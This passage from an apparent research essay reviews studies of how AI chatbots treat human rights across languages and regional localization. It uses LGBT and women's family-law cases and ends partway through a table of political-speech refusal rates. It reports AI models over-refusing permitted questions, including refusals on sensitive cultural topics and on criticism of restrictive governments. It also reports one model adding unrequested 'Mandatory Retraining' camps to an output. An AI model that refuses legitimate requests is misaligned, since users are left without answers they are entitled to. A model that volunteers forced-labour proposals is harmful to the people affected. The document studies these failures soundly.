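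The choice of model mattered more. Across the same four languages, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 2.27 and GPT-3.5 averaged 3.51.

A higher score doesn't always mean a model has accepted a violation. One mild scenario under "freedom from slavery" describes three months of compulsory national service with a stipend, and many democracies have required something similar. Human rights law also lets governments restrict many rights in an emergency, and the models accepted severe restrictions most readily after natural disasters. But neither point explains why a model's answer should change with the language.

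### Translation errors and disagreement between raters

Some of the difference may come from the translations. In one scenario that the researchers print in full, a hurricane leaves much of the country without power. The Chinese version uses *quanli*, which means power in the sense of authority, instead of the word for electricity. A Chinese reader could conclude that the government had lost control of much of the country, which would make its surveillance of the shelters easier to justify. The researchers checked the translations by translating them back into English and comparing them with the original. This check would probably miss the mistake, because *quanli* translates back as "power".

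One badly translated sentence cannot explain a gap across all the scenarios, but native speakers would have to check the other translations before anyone could attribute the gap to the language itself.

The right score is also unclear. Four computer science students rated 20 of the English scenarios on the same scale. Pairs of students gave a scenario the same rating only 21% of the time, and each student's average rating fell somewhere between 2.10 and 3.60. That range is nearly three times the gap between the English and Chinese scores, so this study can't establish that 3.39 is too high or 2.85 too low.

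The grading of the models' answers was somewhat more reliable. Two students graded the same 100 answers and agreed on 56%. GPT-4.1 agreed with one student on 80% and with the other on 62%. A systematic translation problem could make all eleven models score higher in Chinese, but random grading errors would not.

### Newer models in sixteen languages

The researchers queried those models between June and October 2025, and developers have since replaced GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and most of the others. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of models in use in early 2026, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The test covered 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, among them democracy, gender, religion and immigration. For each combination, the model wrote some passages in favor of a position, some against it and some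 meant to be neutral. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Because the model had written both sides, they did not need their own definition of the political centre.

The neutral passages shifted with the language. Factors involving language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, and factors involving the model for only 12%. The earlier study, in which models differed more than languages did, measured something different. In that study, a model that is unusually willing to accept restrictions gets a high score. Amayuelas and colleagues compared each model only with its own arguments, so their method can miss a bias that affects everything the model writes.

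The 62% is also a share of only a small part of the variation between passages. 88% of all the variation was among passages with the same model, language and topic, and it came mostly from how the researchers had worded the request. Rephrasing a question in English may therefore change the answer more than asking it in Thai.

No language produced a consistent political lean. Language affected the answers most on democracy and gender and least on renewable energy, and two languages that diverged on one topic could agree or reverse positions on another. The shifts matched the cultural values of the languages' speakers no better than chance. A person who asks about democracy in Hindi may get a different answer from one who asks in English, but there is no good reason to expect the Hindi answer to reflect Indian values more closely.

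Translation could explain part of this result too, because every model received the same translated phrases. Swapping near-synonyms within a language moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language. The translations would have to differ by considerably more than those synonyms did to explain the whole effect.

By contrast, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that asking in a country's language can bring a model's answers significantly closer to public opinion there. That study used opinion surveys rather than free text, so both findings may be right.

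Models can also vary too little. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that people and models drew from the same stories in different languages. Nearly all the models gave more similar morals across languages than people did. The two exceptions were small models whose morals were probably just worse. This result is as fair a reason to worry that AI will impose one culture's outlook as the Chinese scores are to worry about fragmentation.

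### Which rights models defend, and for whom

In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Parent and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, in English only, 23 questions about civil and political rights for each of 205 nationalities and stateless peoples, such as whether Kurds should have the right to own property. They counted an answer as *hedging* if it mentioned an opposing view without strongly rejecting it, and as *non-affirmation* if it did not amount to a yes. Explaining how poorly a country protects a right in practice did not count as hedging. Two AI models judged the answers, and an answer counted only if both agreed. One of the judges, GPT-4.1 Mini, was also one of the seven models tested.

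Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged on at least one question for 28.6% of the groups, and GPT-4.1 did so for 10.7%. For the other four commercial models, the figure was between 2.4% and 3.9%. The commercial models failed to affirm at least one right for between 2.4% and 11.1% of groups. One hedged answer out of 23 is enough for a group to count, so these figures make hedging look more common than it was. Claude Sonnet 4's 2.4%, for example, comes from six hedged answers out of more than 4,700. Gemini 2.5 Pro's record is more worrying because it hedged on six of the 23 questions for people from Cuba and Singapore, and on five for Palestinians and Sahrawis.

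Javed and colleagues conclude that a group's identity affects the answers more than whether the group is stateless or its country is in conflict. This comparison is unfair because it relies on Cramér's V, a 0-to-1 measure of association that chance inflates more when there are more groups. With 205 groups and this many questions, chance alone would produce a score of about 0.2, and most of the models' scores for hedging were close to that. If the groups were only divided into stateless and not, chance would produce a score close to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.31 is better evidence that a model supports some groups' rights less firmly than others'.

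No model hedged on slavery or torture for any group. The models hedged most on the right to take part in elections, and they failed to affirm the right to return to one's country more often than any other right. They also hedged a lot on the rights to property and protest. Some of this hedging may be caution about ambiguous questions, since saying that Catalans have a right to a nationality could sound like support for independence. Hedging on elections is harder to excuse this way, because article 21 of the UDHR guarantees everyone the right to take part in the government of their country.

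Models therefore already seem to rank rights, whether or not anyone intended it. Similarly, models in the eight-language study were most protective of freedom from torture, the presumption of innocence and recognition before the law, and accepted limits most readily on property, movement and education. On average, every model accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than on civil and political ones. But the study classifies property and movement as civil and political rights, so that division explains only part of the ranking.

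Human rights law makes some of the same distinctions. It gives a model grounds to treat a curfew as easier to justify than torture, but not to hedge on whether people should be able to vote.

Models also uphold the bans on slavery and torture less consistently than their answers to these direct questions suggest. Raad and colleagues put more pointed questions, including dilemmas and simulations, to ChatGPT 5.1, Grok 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Fanar 2, the newer version of Qatar's chatbot. They judged that Grok's answers conflicted with the UDHR's article on slavery on 11 of 17 questions and Gemini's on eight, compared with two for Fanar and none for ChatGPT. On the article about torture, they found conflicts in 16 of 33 answers from Grok, 15 from Gemini, three from Fanar and two from ChatGPT.

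Some of these verdicts, like those described earlier, are debatable, and the researchers meant the questions to be harder than everyday ones. One prompt told the models to simulate a system that ranks workers by output, and the researchers marked three models down for doing so. But Gemini's version also added "Mandatory Retraining" camps for the least productive workers, which nobody had requested. A model can affirm that everyone should be free from slavery and still propose something close to forced labour when the question does not mention slavery.

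### Do less Western models violate more rights?

Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for populations that are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) asked in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* whether models whose answers are less like those of WEIRD populations produce more statements that conflict with human rights. If they do, making models more representative of the world could also make such statements more common.

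Five models answered multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, and the researchers compared the results with people's answers in dozens of countries. Three of the models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, then judged whether each answer violated any article of the UDHR or of three regional human rights documents. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three classified it as one.

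Zhou and colleagues report that BLOOM and Qwen, the less WEIRD models, were 2% to 4% more likely to produce violations, but the pattern is less clear in their full results. In the table, a higher number in the second column means a model's answers were more like those of Western countries. The other columns show the share of answers the judges counted as violations.

| Model | Match with Western countries | UDHR | ASEAN declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
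|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

The gap of 2% to 4% appears only when the comparison is with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 matched Western countries best, yet it had almost as many violations as Qwen under the UDHR. Under all three regional documents, it had more violations than BLOOM, the least Western of the five models. GPT-4 had the fewest violations under every document, but that may be because it was the most capable model or had the most careful safety training. Five models are too few to separate these explanations from the effect of Western values.

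The judging method also accounts for part of the result. One survey question asks how often opposition candidates are prevented from running "in this country's elections". GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of the right to take part in government, even though reporting an abuse is not endorsing it. The researchers report that people in Pakistan were the most likely to give such answers and people in Canada the least. If the Pakistani respondents were describing their elections accurately, a model that correctly agreed with them would look both less Western and worse on human rights.

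Other items are better evidence. GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed with the statement that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is, and BLOOM and Llama-3 agreed with the statement that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. People may hold such opinions without violating anyone's rights, but a chatbot that endorses them to millions of users could seriously harm women's equality. On items like these, matching local opinion can conflict with supporting equal rights.

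The judges agreed with human verdicts on 91% of 150 sampled answers, but this is less impressive than it looks because only about 14% of all answers counted as violations. If the sample was typical, a judge that never found a violation would have been right about 86% of the time. The judges' 9% error rate is also larger than most of the differences between the models. All five models are now obsolete, so even a sound version of this result would be weak evidence about current ones.

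### How question format changes the result

Zhou and colleagues asked the models every survey question in one fixed format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much the format matters. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. Neither change affects what the question means, but the models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. A researcher who used only one layout could easily mistake the layout's effect for a cultural preference.

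Telling the models which country to represent did not solve the problem. Even with a prompt that the researchers had optimised on real survey answers, the models' answers were on average almost twice as far from those of people in that country as the answers of people in different countries were from each other.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a well-known finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. The model preferred some countries to others when it was forced to choose, but when the researchers added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. They attribute the original ranking largely to the forced choice. That is plausible, but a model may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable reply and still be biased in a decision that offers no neutral option, such as whom to evacuate first.

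The human rights tests have the same weakness. In the eight-language study, none of the eleven models differed significantly from the four students when replying with a number, but nine did when writing a paragraph, mostly by accepting restrictions more readily. Javed and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash hedged on 2.9% of groups, but on 21.3% when they added the words "Given their history" to the question.

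Test results also depend on which AI model judges the answers. When Raad and colleagues gave AI judges 711 answers that humans had found only partly aligned with the UDHR, a ChatGPT model marked 62% of them as misaligned, while Fanar marked 91% as aligned. A company could therefore make the same regional chatbot look much better or worse by choosing a different judge.

These problems affect absolute scores more than comparisons. If researchers use the same model, questions, format and judge, a consistent difference between two languages still needs an explanation. An absolute claim, such as that a model violates human rights 14% of the time, is much harder to defend.

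### From accidental to deliberate differences

The models in these tests answered differently across languages without being told to. The closest thing to deliberate localization is an experiment in the eight-language study. Researchers used standing instructions to tell each model to be a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority, then compared its scores. In English, the average differed between the two instructions by 3.10 points out of a possible 4, nearly six times the gap between English and Chinese on the European scenarios.

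Models differed greatly in how far they followed these instructions. Gemma 3 27B was one of the least accepting models by default, averaging 2.27, but when told to act as a defender of government authority, it came close to endorsing everything. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction in English, but the instructions changed its answers much more in Romanian and Chinese. A developer who tested only in English would have overestimated how well that model resists such instructions in the other two languages.

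This is strong evidence that an operator can change a model's stance on rights much more than a change of language does, but weaker evidence about the regional chatbots that governments commission. A model told to defend government authority may just be arguing the side it was assigned. A ministry's instructions might be subtler, and fine-tuning might have different effects from any instruction.

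Raad and colleagues tested four chatbots, including Fanar 2, a chatbot built for Arabic speakers. They judged 10.2% of Fanar's answers misaligned, the lowest share of the four, but only 50.3% fully aligned, compared with 73.1% for ChatGPT. They could not evaluate another 12.5% because Fanar refused, evaded the question or had its answer blocked. They asked in English and did not test the same model without its regional training, so these figures don't show whether that training made Fanar better or worse on human rights.

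A proper test would compare one model before and after localization, using questions in the local language that native speakers had checked. It would also need to ask about more than the model's opinions, because the tests described here mainly examine whether models endorse a right or accept limits on it. Those tests can detect divergent answers but reveal little about divergent standards or lost access. Researchers could start by asking the chatbot questions that a detainee's family in Beijing or Delhi might ask, such as whether any international agreement protects him and how they can use it.

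## Sexual orientation and gender equality as test cases

A developer who wants a chatbot to respect a country's values on sexuality or marriage will often find that its authorities disagree. Most citizens may want to keep a law that their highest court has struck down. A government may have joined a treaty on women's equality but kept family courts that follow other rules. UN human rights bodies may disagree with both the voters and the government. Mistakes are also more serious here than on most subjects, because someone who acts on a bad answer could go to prison or lose custody of her children.

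Two hypothetical users show the difficulty. A sixteen-year-old boy in a country where sex between men is a crime tells a chatbot that he thinks he is gay and asks who can help him. A woman in another country, where men are the legal guardians of their female relatives, asks how she can divorce her husband.

### Criminal laws and public opinion

As of May 2026, 65 UN member states had laws against consensual same-sex acts, according to *Pride Month*, a summary of laws by ILGA World, an international federation of LGBTI organisations. The total had risen in 2025 for the first time in almost a decade. Niger's military government then made homosexuality a crime in June 2026, and a court struck down Trinidad and Tobago's ban in November. Stewart (2026) therefore still counts 65 in *Homosexuality is now illegal in 65 nations; total once was 90*, compared with more than 90 at the start of the 2000s.

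Penalties vary widely. The Gay UK's *Where Is It Still Illegal to Be Gay in 2026?* (2026) lists seven states whose laws prescribe death for some same-sex acts: Brunei, Iran, Mauritania, Nigeria (in twelve northern states), Saudi Arabia, Uganda and Yemen. The law is unclear in five more, including the United Arab Emirates, for which OpenAI was reportedly tuning a version of ChatGPT. But Brunei and Mauritania have moratoriums on executions, and some countries rarely enforce their laws.

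Other laws restrict what people may say. GCN's *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew for first time* reports that at least 63 countries limit freedom of expression on these subjects. According to ILGA World, Kazakhstan and Belarus recently banned sharing information on "non-traditional sexual orientations". Such a law could affect a chatbot's answer to the boy even where sex between men is legal.

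Public opinion is just as divided. In 2019, the Pew Research Center asked people in 34 countries whether society should accept homosexuality. The share who said yes ranged from 94% in Sweden to 7% in Nigeria, with a median of 52%. Even 7% of Nigerian adults is millions of people. Opinion can also change quickly. In India the figure rose from 15% in 2014 to 37% in 2019, so a model fitted to the older survey would have misrepresented Indian opinion within five years.

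Answers about women's equality depend much more on the question asked. In the same survey, a median of 94% said it was important for women to have the same rights as men, but a median of 40% said men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. A developer could cite either figure as evidence of local values.

### *Toonen v. Australia* and the dispute over treaties

No core UN human rights treaty mentions sexual orientation. The main legal argument against criminalizing same-sex relations comes from a complaint by Nicholas Toonen, a campaigner in Tasmania, Australia, where sex between men was a crime even in private. In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), the UN Human Rights Committee found that the law violated the right to privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

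Tasmania defended the law on grounds of public health and morals. The committee replied that criminalization tended to hinder HIV prevention by driving people underground. It also refused to treat morals as exclusively a domestic matter, because states could then protect almost any intrusion on privacy from review. Tasmania had not enforced the law for several years, which made it hard to argue that Tasmania's morals depended on it. The committee's decisions do not bind states as a court's judgment would, but Australia's parliament passed a law to override Tasmania's. Tasmania repealed its ban in 1997.

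The committee added that the word "sex" in the covenant's bans on discrimination includes sexual orientation. It gave no reasons, and many states have objected to such readings. In 2008, Syria told the UN General Assembly, on behalf of nearly 60 states, that the notion of sexual orientation had no legal foundation in any human rights instrument. In 2016, the Human Rights Council voted 23 to 18, with six abstentions, to create a post for an expert on violence and discrimination against LGBT people. The council has since renewed the post.

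The objecting states have a fair point about consent, since few of the governments that negotiated the covenant in the 1960s could have expected this reading. Their objection is stronger against the committee's remark that "sex" includes sexual orientation than against its finding on privacy. The covenant already gave everyone a right to privacy, so the committee only had to decide whether punishing adults for consensual sex at home was arbitrary. The covenant's list of forbidden grounds for discrimination ends with "other status", so sexual orientation could count even if "sex" does not include it.

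A chatbot can accurately tell the boy that the UN committee regards laws like his country's as a violation of the covenant, that many governments reject the committee's view, and whether his country has joined the covenant. It should not say that a treaty expressly protects gay people, because none of the core treaties does.

### Reservations to the women's convention

The woman's case is almost the reverse. Article 16 of the 1979 women's convention (CEDAW) explicitly gives spouses the same rights "during marriage and at its dissolution". Nearly every state has joined the convention, but many entered *reservations* to this article, which are statements that a state does not accept part of a treaty.

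Egypt bases its reservation to the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW) on its account of Islamic law. Under that account, a husband must pay his bride a dower and support her, and she keeps full control of her own property. In return, she needs a judge's ruling to divorce him, but he can divorce her without one. Saudi Arabia's reservation is much broader and covers any term that conflicts with Islamic law. Some non-Muslim countries have made similar exceptions. Israel entered a reservation to protect the marriage laws of its religious communities, and India declared that it would not interfere in a community's personal affairs without that community's consent.

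The convention forbids reservations that are incompatible with its purpose, and the committee that monitors it says that reservations to article 16 are incompatible. The governments that made these reservations disagree, although some have since withdrawn them. Morocco did so in 2011 and Tunisia in 2014.

These reservations are useful to a chatbot because each government has publicly stated which rule it rejects, and usually why. The chatbot can tell the woman what article 16 says, what her government refused to accept, and how the committee responded. She would not learn about the right from a regional version that mentioned only the reservation, and she might expect a judge to apply article 16 if the reservation were left out.

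### Massad and the colonial sodomy laws

Joseph Massad, a scholar of Arab intellectual history at Columbia University, made the best-known case that gay rights are a Western export. *Desiring Arabs* (2007) argues that many Arab men who have sex with men do not think of themselves as a distinct kind of person. According to Massad, Western-led campaigns, which the book calls the "Gay International", assume that everyone is either homosexual or heterosexual. Massad argues that by demanding rights for "gays", these campaigns push people into categories many would reject and draw police attention to conduct the authorities had largely ignored.

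The case of Niger partly supports this. Homosexuality was legal there until June 2026, though heavily stigmatised. Associated Press' *Niger military junta introduces new penal code criminalizing homosexuality* (2026) quotes the new code, which sets a prison term of five to ten years for "LGBTQIA+" acts. The junta used an acronym coined by Western activists to define a crime. This shows that the categories can spread in harmful ways, but the junta is still responsible for the prison sentences.

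A common reply to Massad is that Europeans exported the prohibition. In Outright International's *Global Map* (2026), 48 of the 65 criminalizing states have laws with colonial origins or influences. Alistair Stewart of the Human Dignity Trust says in PinkNews' *All 65 countries where it’s illegal to be LGBTQ+ in 2025* (2024) that the colonial powers sometimes imposed these laws on societies where same-sex activity was not necessarily taboo. In Tunisia, a commission set up by the French protectorate drafted the 1913 code that criminalizes sodomy. Tunisia's precolonial code did not explicitly mention homosexuality.

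But the figure of 48 includes weak connections as well as strong ones. Senegal wrote its ban five years after independence, and some scholars trace Lebanon's to local Maronite Christian thought as well as to France. The laws of Iran, Saudi Arabia and Burkina Faso originated locally. Even a law that began under colonial rule may have strong local support today. Uganda inherited a British ban, but its own parliament passed the much harsher act of 2023.

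The colonial record undermines governments' claims that a ban inherited from colonial rule is ancestral culture. It does not refute Massad, because Europeans could have exported both the ban and, later, the identity that people now use to oppose it.

The court case in Trinidad and Tobago shows how hard it is to say which side is foreign. Jason Jones, a gay Trinidadian, challenged laws against "buggery" and other sex acts. JCPC's *The Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago and others v Jason Jones* (2026), the official summary of the case, notes that one of the laws made an exception for a man and a woman in private. A Trinidadian judge ruled for Jones in 2018, but the country's appeal court largely reversed the ruling in 2025. The case then went to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, which still hears the country's final appeals. According to ABC News' *Top UK appeals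 court rules gay sex not a crime* (2026), the committee ruled unanimously that the laws "cannot be regarded as reasonably justifiable". The government, evangelical churches and the largest Hindu organisation had all opposed Jones. A court in the former colonial capital overturned a law of colonial origin at a local citizen's request, against the local government's wishes.

Massad's argument is more useful as advice about language. The boy may not want a label, and a chatbot that congratulates him on discovering his identity could be imposing one. The chatbot can use his own words instead. He can need protection without claiming an identity, since most of these laws punish acts.

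### Musawah, Okin and her critics

A Muslim woman can find arguments for equality in her own religion. Activists and scholars launched the movement Musawah ("equality" in Arabic) in Kuala Lumpur in 2009 to reform Muslim family law. Its members distinguish *sharia*, which Muslims believe God revealed, from *fiqh*, the rules that human jurists derived from it. They argue that men's authority over wives and guardianship over female relatives belong to *fiqh*. Jurists made those rules for societies in which men supported women, they say, so Muslims may revise them now that many women support their families. Musawah also relies on national constitutions, international human rights and evidence about how families live.

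Musawah's interpretation, like An-Na'im's reading of the Quran, is contested. Many religious scholars treat male guardianship as settled, and some secular feminists think it is a mistake to argue for women's rights in religious terms. A chatbot should not present either Musawah's view or the view that supports male guardianship as what Islam teaches.

The American philosopher Susan Moller Okin explained why outsiders so often hear only one of these views. In her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, she asked whether giving minority groups special rights to preserve their cultures harms women in those groups. France, for example, had quietly let immigrant men bring in several wives. When reporters asked the wives, many described polygamy as barely tolerable. Okin argued that cultures largely regulate home and family life, where men often hold power over women, and that the older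 men who usually speak for a group have an interest in keeping that power. She concluded that nobody should grant group rights without consulting the group's women, especially the younger ones.

Critics objected that Okin treated minority cultures as more uniform and more patriarchal than they are. The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri complained that Okin wrote about Islam as an outsider and overlooked Muslim women's own arguments for equality. Leti Volpp, another legal scholar, argued that people blame culture when an immigrant man beats his wife but blame the individual when a white American does. Ayelet Shachar, a political theorist, accepted much of Okin's worry but did not want women to have to choose between their rights and their community. Shachar proposed splitting authority within family law, so that a religious body might decide whether a marriage has ended while the state divides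 the property.

Okin wrote about minorities within liberal countries, where a woman who leaves her community can usually turn to the state. The woman in the guardianship example cannot count on the state's help, so her chatbot may matter more to her. Okin's point about who speaks for a group applies to regional settings because a company would usually negotiate them with a ministry. Al-Hibri's and Volpp's objections are good reasons for a chatbot not to tell the woman that her religion is the problem. They are also reasons to tell her about Musawah, but they do not justify hiding her legal options.

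### A ladder of five responses

A regional chatbot could respond to either user in several ways, which can be roughly ordered from most protective to most harmful. The table shows which of these responses three kinds of floor would exclude. "Leaves open" means that whether the floor excludes a response depends on further facts.

| Response | Accuracy and honesty | Minimal list | Thick list |
|---|---|---|---|
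| State the law and warn of danger | Permits | Permits | Permits, and requires it if the user's question turns on the law |
| Describe local views | Permits, if accurate | Permits | Permits |
| Withhold health information | Permits, if the chatbot discloses the omission | Leaves open, unless a life is at risk | Forbids |
| Endorse the prohibition | Forbids only false reasons | Leaves open, but forbids endorsing death or torture | Forbids, if equality covers how the chatbot treats its users |
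| Pass the user's data to the authorities | Leaves open, but forbids lying about it | Forbids if death or torture is likely | Forbids |

*Stating the law* can protect the boy, even if it might seem like taking the government's side. A chatbot with the default assumptions of a liberal country might encourage him to confide in a teacher without warning him that the teacher could report him. He needs to know what the law punishes, how severely, and whether it also covers people who help. Niger's new code, for example, punishes witnesses at a same-sex wedding. Human Rights Watch has documented police in the Middle East and North Africa using fake dating profiles and searching phones, so the chatbot should warn him about those risks too. If he uses a model that runs on his own phone, as Albergotti suggests people in censored countries may do, no company holds a record of the conversation, but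 the police could still find it on the phone.

Overstating the law also does harm. If the boy hears that "being gay is illegal" when the law punishes only certain acts, he may be afraid to see a doctor and will be easier to blackmail. The law can also change faster than models are updated. By December 2026, a model trained that May without access to an up-to-date source would wrongly tell a user in Niger that he had nothing to fear from the law and a user in Trinidad that he was a criminal.

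An accurate statement of the law may show the woman options that her relatives have not mentioned. Since 2000, Egypt has allowed a wife to end her marriage without proving fault if she gives up her financial claims and returns the dower. A woman who hears only that "divorce is the husband's right" would not know to ask about this. She also needs to know the risks. Under some family laws, for instance, a wife who leaves home before filing may lose her right to financial support.

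*Describing local views* helps if the description is complete. The boy should know that his parents may well react badly and, if the chatbot has evidence of it, that some people in his country disagree with the majority. The woman may want to hear the views of the leading religious scholars as well as Musawah's. This rung violates none of the floors in the table.

A minimum standard of accuracy and honesty starts to fall short when a chatbot *withholds health information*. A chatbot that tells the boy it cannot discuss HIV for legal reasons has said nothing false. A minimal list of rights might require an answer if he is suicidal or has been exposed to the virus, because his life is then at risk. Shue's list of basic rights would go further because it includes minimal preventive health care. A thick list includes rights to health and information, so it requires the chatbot to answer.

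Governments may cite the boy's age, which is a good reason to leave out sexual detail but not to leave out how to avoid infection or where to get help. UN News (2026) reports that the EU's highest court ruled in April against a broader restriction, Hungary's 2021 ban on content for children about sexual orientation and gender identity.

*Endorsing the prohibition* means telling the boy that he deserves punishment, or the woman that a good wife stays. Accuracy rules out supporting this with false claims, such as that homosexuality is a mental illness, but it does not settle the moral judgement. The best objection is that the chatbot would discriminate by treating these users as less than equal to others who ask for help. This objection is clearer for the woman, since the treaties explicitly prohibit sex discrimination. For the boy, it depends on either the disputed reading of the covenant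 or a moral argument for equality independent of the treaties.

*Passing data to the authorities* is the worst response, yet a floor of accuracy and honesty would allow it if the chatbot's terms of use disclosed it. A rule that models must obey local law could even require it. Kazeev and Phan try to avoid this by treating lawfulness mainly as a ban on things like fabricating evidence, not as a duty to carry out every lawful request. Under that reading, a model may refuse to pass on the data but doesn't have to. A minimal list clearly protects the boy in the seven states where he could face death, but less clearly where he faces prison. For the woman, the "authority" may be her own guardian, and a message to him could put her in immediate danger even if the police never saw it.

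OpenAI's red lines against persecution and mass surveillance would probably prohibit reporting the boy. They are less clear about sending a single message to a woman's guardian, which a ministry could describe as a family service.

### Does safety training suppress local knowledge?

Models sometimes refuse to discuss these subjects even where no government has asked for this. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, in English and in Arabic, Persian or Turkish. Models that had completed the full course of training refused 23.9% of the questions on sensitive subjects, such as homosexuality and domestic violence, compared with 12.4% of harmless ones.

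The researchers argue that the models have often learned what people in these countries think, but that safety training keeps it out of their answers. When a model refused to answer, they used the probabilities it had assigned to each possible answer to calculate the one it would have given. They scored this hidden answer from 0 to 1 by how close it came to the country's survey average. The hidden answers scored 0.718, while the answers that models gave openly to sensitive questions scored 0.690.

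That gap is small, about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The two scores also cover different questions, so the models may have refused questions whose answers were easier to guess. Where nearly everyone disapproves of homosexuality, for instance, a crude guess will come close to the average. The gap in average scores also did not persist when the researchers widened the set of sensitive questions from 29 to 222.

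The evidence from successive versions of one model is more convincing. Over three stages of training, its refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 35.7%, while the answers it did give became no less accurate. This suggests that the later training increased refusals without reducing the model's knowledge.

Models refused questions about LGBTQ+ people most often, 42% of the time, but were fairly accurate when they answered, so the boy is more likely to be refused an answer. They readily answered questions about gender equality, but their answers were poor, so the woman is more likely to get a wrong account of what people around her believe.

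Asking in the local language slightly reduced accuracy for nearly every model, perhaps because the models are weaker in those languages. In Arabic, models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English, although the surveys show real differences between those countries. The refusal problem also extends beyond American companies, since the Saudi model ALLaM had the largest gap between sensitive and harmless questions. GPT-5 had almost no gap and was the most accurate model on sensitive questions, so developers can reduce the problem.

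Earlier research found open hostility as well as silence. *Out of Sight Out of Mind* (Elsafoury and Hartmann, 2025) tested 23 older language models in Arabic, English and German for links between social groups and abusive language. The bias was stronger against non-binary people, LGBTQIA+ people and Black women. But some models could barely follow instructions in Arabic, so the comparison between languages is unreliable.

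### Describing a view and endorsing it

Some refusals come from confusing moral judgements with factual claims about public opinion. A model that declines to say whether homosexuality is justifiable may reasonably be avoiding a moral judgement. But a survey can establish what most Jordanians think about it, so a model that declines to report their view is withholding a fact.

Zahraei and colleagues tested a similar distinction. In some prompts they told the model to imagine being a person of a given nationality, and in others they asked how an average person of that nationality would respond. On sensitive questions, asking about the average person improved accuracy 2.6 times as much as role-play did, and it also reduced refusals. But the answers then clustered more tightly around the average, which understates how much people in a country disagree and can mislead the boy almost as badly as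 a refusal.

Some tests of cultural fit reward answers that endorse a community's norms over answers that only describe them. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026), native Arabic speakers from five countries rated answers to 1,623 prompts from 1 to 5 on how well they fitted widely recognised community norms. The project comes from the institute that built the Qatari filter. On vice and prohibited conduct, GPT-5 averaged 2.49 and the Qatari chatbot Fanar 3.77. When raters gave GPT-5 a low score, they cited a secular or Western framing 33% of the time and excessive neutrality 14% of the time, and rarely cited factual errors. Fanar's low scores came most often from errors, including invented sayings of the Prophet.

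The raters' complaint is often reasonable. A Muslim who asks whether something is permitted usually wants a religious ruling, not a survey of world opinion. A chatbot can answer by attributing rulings to the main schools of Islamic law, which still describes those rulings rather than endorsing them. On the most contested prompts, though, some raters gave an answer a 1 while others gave the same answer a 5, and both sides defended their scores coherently, so even the raters did not share a single set of norms.

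The scale does not distinguish an answer that accurately reports a ruling from one that adopts it. If the boy's question were in such a test, an answer that explained the law, the religious objections and where to get help could lose marks for being neutral, while one that told him to repent might score well. A ministry that chose its chatbot by that score could end up with one that endorses the prohibition, even if it only asked for one that understood the country.

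## How state restrictions reach users through shared models

A chatbot that is the same everywhere can still carry one country's restrictions to users in other countries, so avoiding localization does not necessarily protect universal norms. Two studies from 2026 give evidence of this. One tested whether models refuse to criticise governments that punish criticism, and the other traced Chinese state news into the text that models learn from.

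### Ten models and ten governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board is a group of experts that Meta created and funds to review its decisions about what people may post. In March 2026 its researchers, working from an internet address in Australia, sent each model seven kinds of request in English:

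- Two asked for critical material, namely a protest flyer and a satirical limerick.
- Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether an authority had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it, and whether the user should support it.
- Two asked for an argument that violence against the authority was justified, or for a limerick that depicted or endorsed such violence.

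The requests covered ten places. Five of them, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. In each place, the requests targeted a named leader, an office such as "the King", a governing institution and the government in general. The researchers repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 answers. They counted evasive answers, such as a flyer that praised the leader, as refusals. Their automatic classifier agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample, so classification errors cannot explain the main result.

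On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a 45% refusal rate for China. The models showed no such gap on the other requests. They refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups and refused more than 90% of the requests about violence.

The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows refusals of critical material by the eight models whose rates the study reports in its text.

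| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
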